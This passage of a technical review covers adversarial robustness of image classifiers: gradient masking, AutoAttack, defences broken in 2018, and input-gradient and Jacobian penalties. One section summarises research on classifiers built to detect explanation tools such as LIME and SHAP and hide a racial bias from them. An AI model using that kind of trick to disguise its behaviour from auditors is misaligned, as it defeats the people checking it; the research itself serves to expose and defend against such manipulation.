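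PGD in the L-infinity ball uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a small gradient wouldn't by itself stop it, but rounding can turn a small gradient into zero. A computer working in 32-bit arithmetic stores a probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ as exactly 1. Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then loses its terms one after another until only zeros are left. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged.

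They demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 network by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before running the same PGD attack. With the original logits, the gradient was zero at almost every input value and PGD achieved little. Division alone made the attack much more effective. In their main tests, an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss left this network with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while a varied set of attacks brought it down to 40.22%. (The network's designers had reported 43.17%, so the saturation had not misled them by much.)

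Undefended networks can also look slightly more robust than they are. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with ten-step PGD on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack failed on 0.25% of them. The L1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.030 on those images, compared with 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.00%, so the small gradients were not a sign of robustness.

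A training penalty on the loss gradient could push a network into this state, because larger logits lower both the task loss and the penalty on images that the network already classifies correctly. They raise both on misclassified images, but a network that fits its training set misclassifies few training images. A penalty on the derivatives of the logits doesn't encourage larger logits, since it grows when the logits grow. Shrinking all the logits is an easy way to lower this penalty, but it makes the network less confident, which raises the task loss.

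### Broken defences in 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat models set by the defences' designers.

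The gradients failed in three ways. Some defences contained a step with no useful derivative. Others added randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run did not hold on the next. A third group passed the image through a long chain of computation in which the gradient vanished or exploded. For each fault, the new attacks substituted a better estimate of the slope. Some of the results, with ε = 0.031 in the re-tests, were:

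| Defence | Accuracy reported by its designers | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image back towards typical images before classifying it. Mądry-style adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

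The second row is the most relevant to training signals added to adversarial training. The combination scored 30%, which is lower than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and could not adapt to a stronger one. A term that masks gradients can therefore make the defence look stronger in the final test and also produce poor adversarial examples during training.

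None of the seven defences was a penalty on input gradients or attributions, so their failure isn't direct evidence against such penalties. A penalty has no built-in step that breaks the derivative, but it can still lead the network to learn weights whose gradients mislead an attack. This kind of masking is harder to spot from a description of the method.

Athalye and colleagues list several results to expect from a defence, and treat a departure from any of them as a symptom of masking. PGD should do at least as well as a single-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as well as a black-box one, since the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. Random sampling inside the ball should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed. A larger ε should raise the attack's success rate, and an attack with no limit on ε should always succeed. The thermometer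 results had shown one of these symptoms from the start, since adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues warn that the symptoms may not cover every case of masking.

### What AutoAttack tests

By 2020 many papers followed published guidelines for evaluation and still overestimated their defences. Croce and Hein blamed the need to tune each attack by hand. PGD has a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make it stall. It usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, which can saturate. And most papers used only PGD or something weaker, so one blind spot could affect the whole evaluation. AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings that stay the same for every network:

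- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss shortens its own steps when progress stalls, and tests whether ordinary PGD failed through bad tuning.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, tests whether the scale of the logits was protecting the network.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, so it approaches the problem from the distance to the boundary.
- Square Attack uses only the network's output scores and a random search. It tests whether the network still resists when gradients play no part.

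The second loss is designed to avoid saturation. In its basic form, it divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 4, 2 and 0, the ratio is 2/4. Multiplying them by ten gives 40, 20 and 0, and the ratio is unchanged at 20/40. AutoAttack uses a version that targets particular wrong classes and is also unaffected by this scaling.

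An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied this rule to 49 networks without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Among networks trained with the signals described earlier, a WideResNet trained with the curvature penalty CURE lost 2.9 points, and a network that Chan and colleagues trained to have image-like Jacobians fell from 15.5% to 0.26%.

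Single attacks failed badly on some networks. One network had 89.48% accuracy when Auto-PGD used the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% when it used the logit ratio. Another used an activation function that keeps only the largest values in each layer. FAB had no effect on it, and the two gradient attacks left it with 39.99% and 32.34% accuracy, but Square Attack, which is a black-box attack, reduced that to 20.44%. A black-box attack that beats the white-box ones is a symptom on the 2018 list.

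Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. It covers perturbations within a norm limit, so it doesn't test, for example, whether a model resists instructions hidden in a web page. They had to modify it for defences with random components by averaging gradients over repeated runs and leaving out the FAB attack. Its settings are fixed, so it cannot exploit a weakness specific to one defence.

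*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this last limit can matter. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already faced some adaptive attack, and circumvented every one using existing techniques. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They allow that some of the ideas behind the defences may improve robustness, if a strong enough evaluation can establish it.

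### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls AutoAttack the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy for each defence. "Best" here means the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, so this separate entry can include results from attacks that beat AutoAttack.

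Papers now tend to combine AutoAttack with some of the older checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack at several values of ε on 1,024 images, and cites a 2019 checklist that also includes adaptive attacks and proof that each attack has converged. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a plot of accuracy against attack strength, and takes the steady gap between its method and the baseline as evidence against obfuscated gradients. This evidence is useful but limited, because the gap can also be steady when the attack is weak against the new method at every strength.

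Even well-established methods need checking. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews the literature on evaluation, reports that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights. It also reports that flawed gradients in the attacks inflated results for defences that clean images with a diffusion model. It rates the question of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses that robust accuracy depends on how an attack is configured and implemented. So robust accuracies from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers used the same attack code and settings.

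### Changing the map without changing the behaviour

An attribution can improve while the network stays as vulnerable as before, even if no attack has gone wrong. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a short proof. Let fᵢ(x) be the logit of class i, and add the same function h(x) to every logit:

f̃ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + h(x),   so   ∇ₓf̃ᵢ = ∇ₓfᵢ + ∇ₓh

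The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so h cancels. The probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient stay the same at every input, but the gradient of each logit can now take any value.

If h is minus the largest logit, the top class always has a logit of zero, and the gradient of that logit is zero everywhere. A penalty on that gradient would then be zero, and a Grad-CAM map for the top class would be blank, although the network would classify every image exactly as before.

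This trick does not affect loss gradients, but a second one does. Srinivas and Fleuret add a sine wave with a small height and a high frequency to the loss. For a single pixel, a wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 and its slope by up to 10. About fifty such waves fit between the image and the edge of a ball with ε = 8/255. An attack that follows the local slope would climb these small waves instead of following the broad shape of the loss, which determines whether adversarial examples exist and has hardly changed. Srinivas and Fleuret also note that loss gradients are close to zero for very confident predictions even without the wave, so noise from training can dominate them.

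These constructions prove that a gradient map need not match behaviour. They don't show that ordinary training produces such mismatches, and Srinivas and Fleuret themselves found that networks trained with a gradient penalty had more informative gradients by their measures. The constructions also help in choosing what to measure. Adding the function h or multiplying the logits doesn't change the ratio of the margin to the norm of the margin's gradient, because h cancels in the margin and the scale factor cancels in the ratio, but the ripple still makes this ratio misleading.

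LIME and SHAP have a different weakness: they query the model on altered copies of the input, which often look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by building classifiers that recognise whether an input is real. Each classifier decides purely by a sensitive feature, such as race, when the record is real and uses a harmless feature otherwise. The data were tables about criminal defendants, US communities and German loan applicants.

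When the classifiers used one harmless feature to hide their bias, LIME ranked that feature as most important, in place of the sensitive one, in 100% of the test cases for defendants and communities and 91% for loan applicants. SHAP did the same in 84% of cases for defendants, 100% for communities and 85% for loan applicants. The classifiers built to fool LIME always made the same decisions on real records as the openly biased ones. Those built to fool SHAP did so in 75% to 91% of cases, so the disguise changed some decisions. The disguise failed when the classifier was poor at telling real inputs from altered ones. *SHLIME* (2025) aims to counter this manipulation.

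Slack and colleagues assumed a dishonest builder. A training program has no intent to deceive, but it will reduce the quantity it is set to minimise in any way the network allows. A penalty based on LIME scores from greyed-out copies of an image directly constrains the network only on those copies, and an attacker will use different inputs.

### Controls for a fair test

A defence needs to be compared with an adversarially trained network that has the same architecture, data and amount of training computation, which is easy to overlook. In the experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, a gradient penalty took five passes through the network per batch, while adversarial training with three PGD steps took eight. They report the difference but don't equalise it. Ordinary training takes two passes and each PGD step adds two more, so the penalty's five passes fall between adversarial training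 with one step (four passes) and with two (six). The baseline's settings should also be searched as thoroughly as the defence's, including the ε used in training, because a gradient penalty acts to first order like a larger ε.

If the method combines an influence term with adversarial images, a second run should set the weight of the influence term to zero and change nothing else. Tramèr and colleagues found many combined defences that were less robust than adversarial training alone, which a comparison with an undefended network would not show. For an attribution penalty, another useful run replaces the attribution map with a random or shuffled one. If robustness rises just as much, the gain did not come from knowing which features matter.

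Both networks should then be tested with AutoAttack and an adaptive attack that targets the influence term's likely side effects. If the term could saturate the loss, the attack should use an objective that ignores the scale of the logits. If it could make the loss less smooth, the attack should include a gradient-free search. A defence that stabilises maps should be tested with an attack on the predictions, because a perturbation can change the label without changing the map. Adversarial examples made on the network without the influence term provide a further check, since they should not fool the network with the term more often than a direct attack does. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends computing results image by image, so that the strongest attack on each image counts.

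Finally, evaluators should increase ε until accuracy reaches zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The classifier must then give them all the same label, so on CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, its true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. At ε = 1 the attacker can replace any image with any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that uses more than one label. If measured accuracy levels off above these values, the attack is failing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran this check with 100-step PGD up to ε = 32/255, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero for both the penalised and the adversarially trained network. Even when accuracy does reach zero, the test can still overestimate it at 4/255 or 8/255, where successful perturbations are much harder to find.

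## How much robustness comes from penalising the whole input gradient?

Penalising the whole input gradient can give an image classifier most of the robustness of adversarial training. In a 2024 test on ImageNet, a network trained with this penalty had 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, compared with 56.12% for an adversarially trained one. Earlier results were less favourable, but the penalty's formula has changed little since the early 1990s, and much of the improvement seems to come from newer networks and optimisers.

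### The computation

One training step with a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient goes like this:

1. Run a batch of clean images forward through the network and compute the task loss L.
2. Work backwards from L to the pixels to obtain the input gradient g, and keep the record of the operations that produced it.
3. Add up the absolute values of g's entries to get ‖g‖₁.
4. Form the weighted sum L + λ‖g‖₁.
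5. Work backwards from this sum to the parameters θ and update them.

The record in step 2 is easy to lose. Training software stores its operations as a graph to apply the chain rule in reverse, and it normally discards the graph after one backward pass. If step 2 returned g as plain numbers, the software would treat ‖g‖₁ as a constant with zero derivative with respect to θ, and the network would train as if there were no penalty.

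A network with a single positive weight w shows what the second backward pass computes. Let the loss be L = log(1 + e^(−wx)), with input x = 1, and write s for 1/(1 + eʷ). The input gradient is −ws, so the penalty is ws, and its derivative with respect to w is

s − ws(1 − s)

The first term is positive because a larger weight makes the output more sensitive to x. The second is negative because a larger weight also makes the network more confident, which flattens the loss. The derivative is about +0.07 at w = 1, so the penalty pushes the weight down. At w = 2 it is about −0.09, so the penalty pushes the weight up, towards the saturated state where a loss gradient can be tiny without any gain in robustness.

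### From character recognition to adversarial attacks

Drucker and Le Cun wanted to train networks that generalise better to test data. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), they reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output, and added a term to the training loss that depends on the network's Jacobian. Their journal paper, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), has the same aim. Research on adversarial examples in deep networks began about twenty years later.

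Ross and Doshi-Velez knew of no earlier analysis of the gradient penalty as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), notMNIST (printed letters) and SVHN. One network had no defence, one used the gradient penalty, and one used adversarial training on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3. A fourth used defensive distillation, in which a network learns from the softened output probabilities of an earlier one. They tested every network on FGSM examples made against each of the four.

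The penalised networks did best at large ε on examples made against other networks, though adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at ε = 0.3 and below. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, and the examples made against them fooled the other networks equally well. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ by accuracy on transferred examples, which may have favoured the penalty in the transfer tests.

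The accuracy figures also make some of the successful attacks look more alarming than they were. When distortion was not tightly limited, the altered digits often came to resemble the attacker's target digit. In a pilot study, 11 participants rated the penalised networks' mistakes as more legitimate than those of the other networks.

On SVHN, the network trained with both the gradient penalty and adversarial training was the most robust to white-box attacks and to ordinary transferred attacks. No network withstood examples made against a penalised network. The adversarial training used single-step FGSM, which is a weaker baseline than PGD training.

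### Penalising every class score

The cross-entropy loss has one gradient per image, but a network with K classes has K logits, each with its own gradient. Jakubovitz and Giryes, in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise all of them through the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian:

‖J‖_F = √( Σₖ Σᵢ (∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)² )

where zₖ is the logit of class k. To first order, the L2 distance from an image to the boundary between the correct class c and another class k is

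(z_c − zₖ) / ‖∇z_c − ∇zₖ‖₂

The denominator is at most √2 · ‖J‖_F, so a smaller Jacobian guarantees a larger distance, to first order, if the logit gap stays the same. The task loss encourages a larger gap, and the penalty shrinks the Jacobian.

Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training had produced an accurate network. On MNIST, this gave slightly better robustness and accuracy than using the penalty from the start. Their main test was DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the class boundaries by flat surfaces and steps towards the nearest one. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with perturbation size as a percentage of the image's L2 length.

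| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean perturbation that fools the network |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The cross-Lipschitz penalty applies to the difference between the gradients of each pair of logits. There are 45 pairs with 10 classes and 499,500 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it becomes impractical at a smaller number of classes than the Jacobian penalty does.

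The last row doesn't show how much a penalty would add to effective adversarial training, because the adversarial training used here barely helped. It followed the early recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues, and on its own it moved the result only from 1.21% to 1.23%. The other attacks in the main experiments were FGSM and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels at a time. None of the main tests used PGD.

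Under JSMA on MNIST, the Jacobian penalty did worse than the plain input-gradient penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest that this is because their penalty limits sensitivity in the L2 norm, whereas JSMA is designed to change as few pixels as possible.

### Replacing the second derivative with a short step

Double backpropagation was slow on large networks, so Finlay and Oberman used the finite difference described earlier instead. Their program treats the direction d of the input gradient g as a constant, so it needs two ordinary backward passes and no second derivatives. For L-infinity attacks they set d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of inputs. The difference in loss divided by the step size h then approximates ‖g‖₁/√N.

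On networks of the size used for CIFAR-10, the method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the penalty took about 34 hours on four consumer-grade GPUs, compared with 20 hours without it.

Their evaluation was stronger than the earlier ones. They attacked 1,000 random images with PGD and three other methods, including one that uses no gradients, and counted the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the CIFAR-10 results for L-infinity attacks were:

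| Training | Clean | Robust, ε = 2/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.06 |
| Adversarial, seven steps, ε = 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial, seven steps, ε = 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.10 |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.22 |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.15 |

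Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 points. That figure is correct for the network trained at ε = 2/255 and tested at 8/255, but the network trained at 8/255 leads by nearly 13 points. The milder adversarial training is better than the stronger penalty in all three accuracy columns. The penalty's clear advantage is that training took less than half as long.

With attacks limited in L2 norm, the order was reversed. The mean distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.81 for the most strongly penalised network and 0.74 for the best adversarially trained one. However, the penalty matched the L2 attacks, whereas the adversarial training had used L-infinity attacks. The penalised network's clean accuracy was also 4 points lower.

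They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare with. Their best gradient-penalised ImageNet network had the correct label among its top five predictions for 47% of images at ε = 2/255, and for only 4% at 8/255.

By 2019, the penalty had shown weaknesses against white-box attacks in one set of tests and had clearly underperformed at 8/255 in another. Researchers had also grown wary of any method that works by making gradients small, after several published defences were broken in 2018. Finlay and Oberman describe the community as greeting such methods with "a healthy dose of skepticism".

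### The ImageNet result of 2024

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the simplest form of the penalty and tested it on a modern network. Their training loss is

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation used to rescale ImageNet pixels, and dividing by it puts ε on the scale that the network receives. The product (ε/σ)‖∇ₓL‖₁ is therefore the first-order estimate of how much the worst attack can raise the loss. Since this term counts 1.5 times as much as the task loss, the objective matches, to first order, adversarial training at 6/255.

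The network was Swin-B, the base size of a transformer for images that computes attention within small windows. Training started from a publicly available network with ordinary training and ran for 100 epochs, about a week on eight GPUs. For comparison they trained a Swin-B from the same kind of start with three-step PGD (PGD-3), using what was then the leading recipe for robust ImageNet classifiers. AutoAttack gave these results:

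| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial (PGD-3) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At ε = 4/255, the penalised network has 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one, and slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy is 0.42 points at 1/255, although adversarial training for that smaller ε might have done better. Under 100-step PGD at many values of ε up to 32/255, the gap grows with ε but stays below 10 points.

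A heavier penalty narrows the robustness gap with adversarial training but lowers clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the network for 30 more epochs with weights of 0.6 on the task loss and 1.4 on the penalty. Robust accuracy rose to 52.48%, and clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%. Adversarial training scores higher than this setting on both measures.

A smaller test on CIFAR-10 used an 18-layer network and ε = 8/255. The penalised network had 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for the adversarially trained network. The 8-point advantage on clean images may partly reflect a poor baseline, since the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the CURE experiments had 79.4% clean accuracy.

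### Smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of the earlier disappointment to ReLU, the activation function in most convolutional networks. ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A network's input gradient is built from its weights and these slopes, so it jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The second backward pass should compute how g would respond to a small change in each weight, but it doesn't account for these jumps because the slope is constant on either side of them. As a result, an update that should shrink the gradient may not do so.

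Two common alternatives, GeLU and SiLU, change slope gradually. GeLU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU computes z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With either function, the second pass can reflect that a unit is about to switch on or off.

To measure the effect, they replaced the ReLUs in a normally trained ResNet-50. The swap alone reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained each version for three epochs, including the one that kept ReLU. They then trained copies of each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or PGD-3, and attacked them with AutoAttack at 4/255.

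| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU adds 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty and 1 point with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty did not learn to classify clean images either, which suggests that optimisation failed. If the penalty had only masked the gradients, clean accuracy should have stayed high. The comparison is convincing because the architecture, training recipe and penalty weight were the same in each case.

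Gradient penalties don't always fail with ReLUs. Finlay and Oberman's networks used them and reached 41% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This may be because their finite difference compares the loss at two points, so units that switch between those points affect the result. But the two papers also used different attacks, datasets and penalty strengths, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies the curvature of activation functions as a separate factor. It uses AutoAttack so that gradient masking does not distort the comparison between architectures.

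### Optimiser settings

Training with the penalty is hard at the start because the gradient norm has to drop so far. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured public Swin-B networks and found that the L1 norm averaged 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. They also found that training collapsed, even with smooth activations, if the learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step size to each parameter.

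They used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, and made several changes to the recipe for adversarial training:

- They halved the peak learning rate, to 0.000625.
- They started the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, at 0.00001. The recipe for adversarial training starts it at a tenth of that.
- They raised the weight of the penalty linearly over the first five epochs.

Earlier researchers who used a non-adaptive optimiser could have seen the same collapse at penalty weights (λ) large enough to improve robustness, and settled for a smaller λ with less effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the earlier failures, but they ran a controlled comparison only for the activation function.

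### Checks for gradient masking

A defence that minimises the loss gradient needs an evaluation that doesn't depend on that gradient. AutoAttack meets much of that need, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues added several checks on the penalised Swin-B:

- Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by 0.02 points.
- Adding the attacks from AutoAttack's larger version raised it by 0.08 points.
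- PGD with 100 steps left 54% accuracy, and AutoAttack left 51.58%.
- The same PGD attack, run on the adversarially trained network and transferred to the penalised one, left 63.59%.
- PGD steps in the L2 direction, still inside the L-infinity ball, left 65%.

As expected, a direct attack works better than a transferred one, and the varied ensemble works better than PGD alone. On CIFAR-10, moving from 50-step PGD with five restarts to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 7.1 points for the penalised network and by 6.8 points for the adversarially trained one. If the penalty had hidden the penalised network's gradients from PGD, that network should have lost much more accuracy than the other.

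These checks make serious masking unlikely, but they don't include an attack designed specifically against this defence, which Tramèr and colleagues recommend. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues rely instead on the variety of attacks in AutoAttack.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

On clean images, the two robust Swin-B networks have almost the same gradient norm and relative curvature. The L2 norm of the loss gradient averages 0.31 for both, and the curvature relative to the gradient averages 2.15 for the penalised network and 2.17 for the adversarially trained one. Ordinary training gives a gradient norm of 28.7 and a relative curvature in the thousands.

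The two networks differ a short distance from the original images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images step by step towards their attacked versions and found that the gradient and curvature rose faster in the penalised network, and the loss ended up higher. They also measured how far the loss departed from a straight line between random pairs of points in the ball. The mean squared error was a little over twice as large for the penalised network (1.86 × 10⁻⁵ against 0.82 × 10⁻⁵).

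They suggest that the penalised network overfits to the clean images. The penalty measures the gradient only at those images, so the loss can stay flat there but steepen nearby. PGD training, by contrast, samples the nearby points where the loss has risen most.

Another difference led nowhere. The adversarially trained network has many more gradient entries very close to zero, mostly in the green channel of the image. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the penalty on that channel, clean accuracy fell from 77.74% to 77.38% and robust accuracy from 51.66% to 51.38%. (Training the gradient to follow the edges in the image, with no penalty on its size, was more successful and gave 35.02% robust accuracy.)

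### Compute costs and cheaper rivals

On the same eight GPUs, a batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 seconds with the penalty and 2.94 seconds with PGD-3 adversarial training. The penalty therefore takes about 63% as long per batch as PGD-3, and about two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

FGSM training takes less computation than PGD-3 training, and slightly less than the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it to train Swin-B, with a random starting point for the attack. It was only 0.8 points behind the penalty under ten-step PGD until it collapsed after epoch 43. At epoch 57 the model had 52% accuracy against FGSM but 9.78% against 100-step PGD, a clear case of catastrophic overfitting. The penalty ran for the full 100 epochs without this problem, so its main advantage over FGSM training is stability.

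Newer single-step methods are more stable too. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A version that adjusts the norm of the attack to prevent this collapse reached 42.43%, with 79.81% clean accuracy. The penalised network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had 39.60% robust accuracy and 77.74% clean accuracy, but it was smaller, so these figures don't settle which method is better for the same compute.

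Neither approach comes near the best results obtained with large amounts of compute. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the top entry by best known robust accuracy is a much larger WideResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, which reaches 73.71%. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained Swin-L, the larger version of Swin-B, kept 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and by mid-2024 the record had risen only to 59.64%. The penalised Swin-B is 8 points below that record. Part of the gap comes from network size, since the adversarially trained Swin-B is only 4.5 points ahead of the penalised one.

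Besides speed, a gradient penalty has the advantage of needing no scores for attacked images. This matters for models that estimate the visual quality of an image, because an attack can change the image's true quality, so the original score may no longer be the right training target. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) explains that basic adversarial training does not carry over directly to these models, and that a 2024 adaptation has to correct the scores of attacked images with a separate quality measure. The same paper lists the gradient penalty among the existing defences.

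The timings don't include tuning. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports that its penalised objective takes more fine-tuning than the ordinary loss. With standard fixed settings, the penalised objective improved robustness but lowered test accuracy by 1–2%.

### Adding the penalty to adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also combined the two methods on ImageNet. They trained the adversarially trained Swin-B for one more epoch with the penalty, computed on PGD-3 images instead of clean ones. Robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%.

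The gain of 0.37 points is very small and could be chance, or a slight shift along the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The paper reports no control run with the extra epoch but without the penalty, and its tables list the basic penalised network at both 51.58% and 51.66%. The small gain also agrees with the first-order theory, in which adding a gradient penalty to adversarial training acts much like a larger ε.

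A penalty may add more when training did not cover the type of attack. Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*, studied attacks that shift pixels slightly instead of changing their values. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, accuracy under a multi-step deformation attack was 48.5% with their strongest input-gradient penalty and 61.3% with ordinary PGD training. Clean accuracy was about 81% in both cases. When they penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels' positions, accuracy under the same attack was 59.6%. Under an optimisation-based deformation attack, however, it was 66.9%, compared with 42.1% for PGD training.

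Combining the position penalty with adversarial training on deformed images raised accuracy against the multi-step attack, the kind used in training, from 67.9% to 68.9%. Accuracy against the optimisation-based attack rose from 50.3% to 76.3%, while clean accuracy fell by about 1 point. The gain against a gradient-free attack was smaller, from 55.7% to 64.7%, so some of the 26-point gain against the optimisation-based attack may come from gradients that had become harder for the optimiser to follow.

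## Is it better to penalise only the features judged harmful?

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applies the gradient penalty only to features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant, and leaves the network's sensitivity to all other features unpenalised. This helps classifiers ignore misleading clues in their training data. The evidence that it stops attackers is much weaker, because few experiments compare a selective penalty with adversarial training, and some of the largest reported gains come from tests with serious faults.

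Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write the 2017 training loss as

L + λ · Σᵢ (mᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ)² + β · ‖θ‖²

where f is the network's output. The mask value mᵢ is 1 for a fully irrelevant feature and 0 for a fully relevant one, and annotators can use values in between. The last term is weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large parameters.

The first-order argument puts a limit on what such a mask can do against an attack. An L-infinity attacker raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient, and with a mask of zeros and ones this norm splits into two parts:

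‖g‖₁ = Σᵢ mᵢ|gᵢ| + Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)|gᵢ|

Penalising only the features judged harmful leaves the attacker free to exploit the others. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, each derivative is 0.001 and an attack at ε = 8/255 lowers the margin by 0.096. If annotators mark a quarter of the inputs as harmful and the penalty brings those derivatives to zero, the attack still lowers the margin by 0.072, which is enough to overturn a margin of 0.05. They would have to mark nearly half of the inputs to prevent this.

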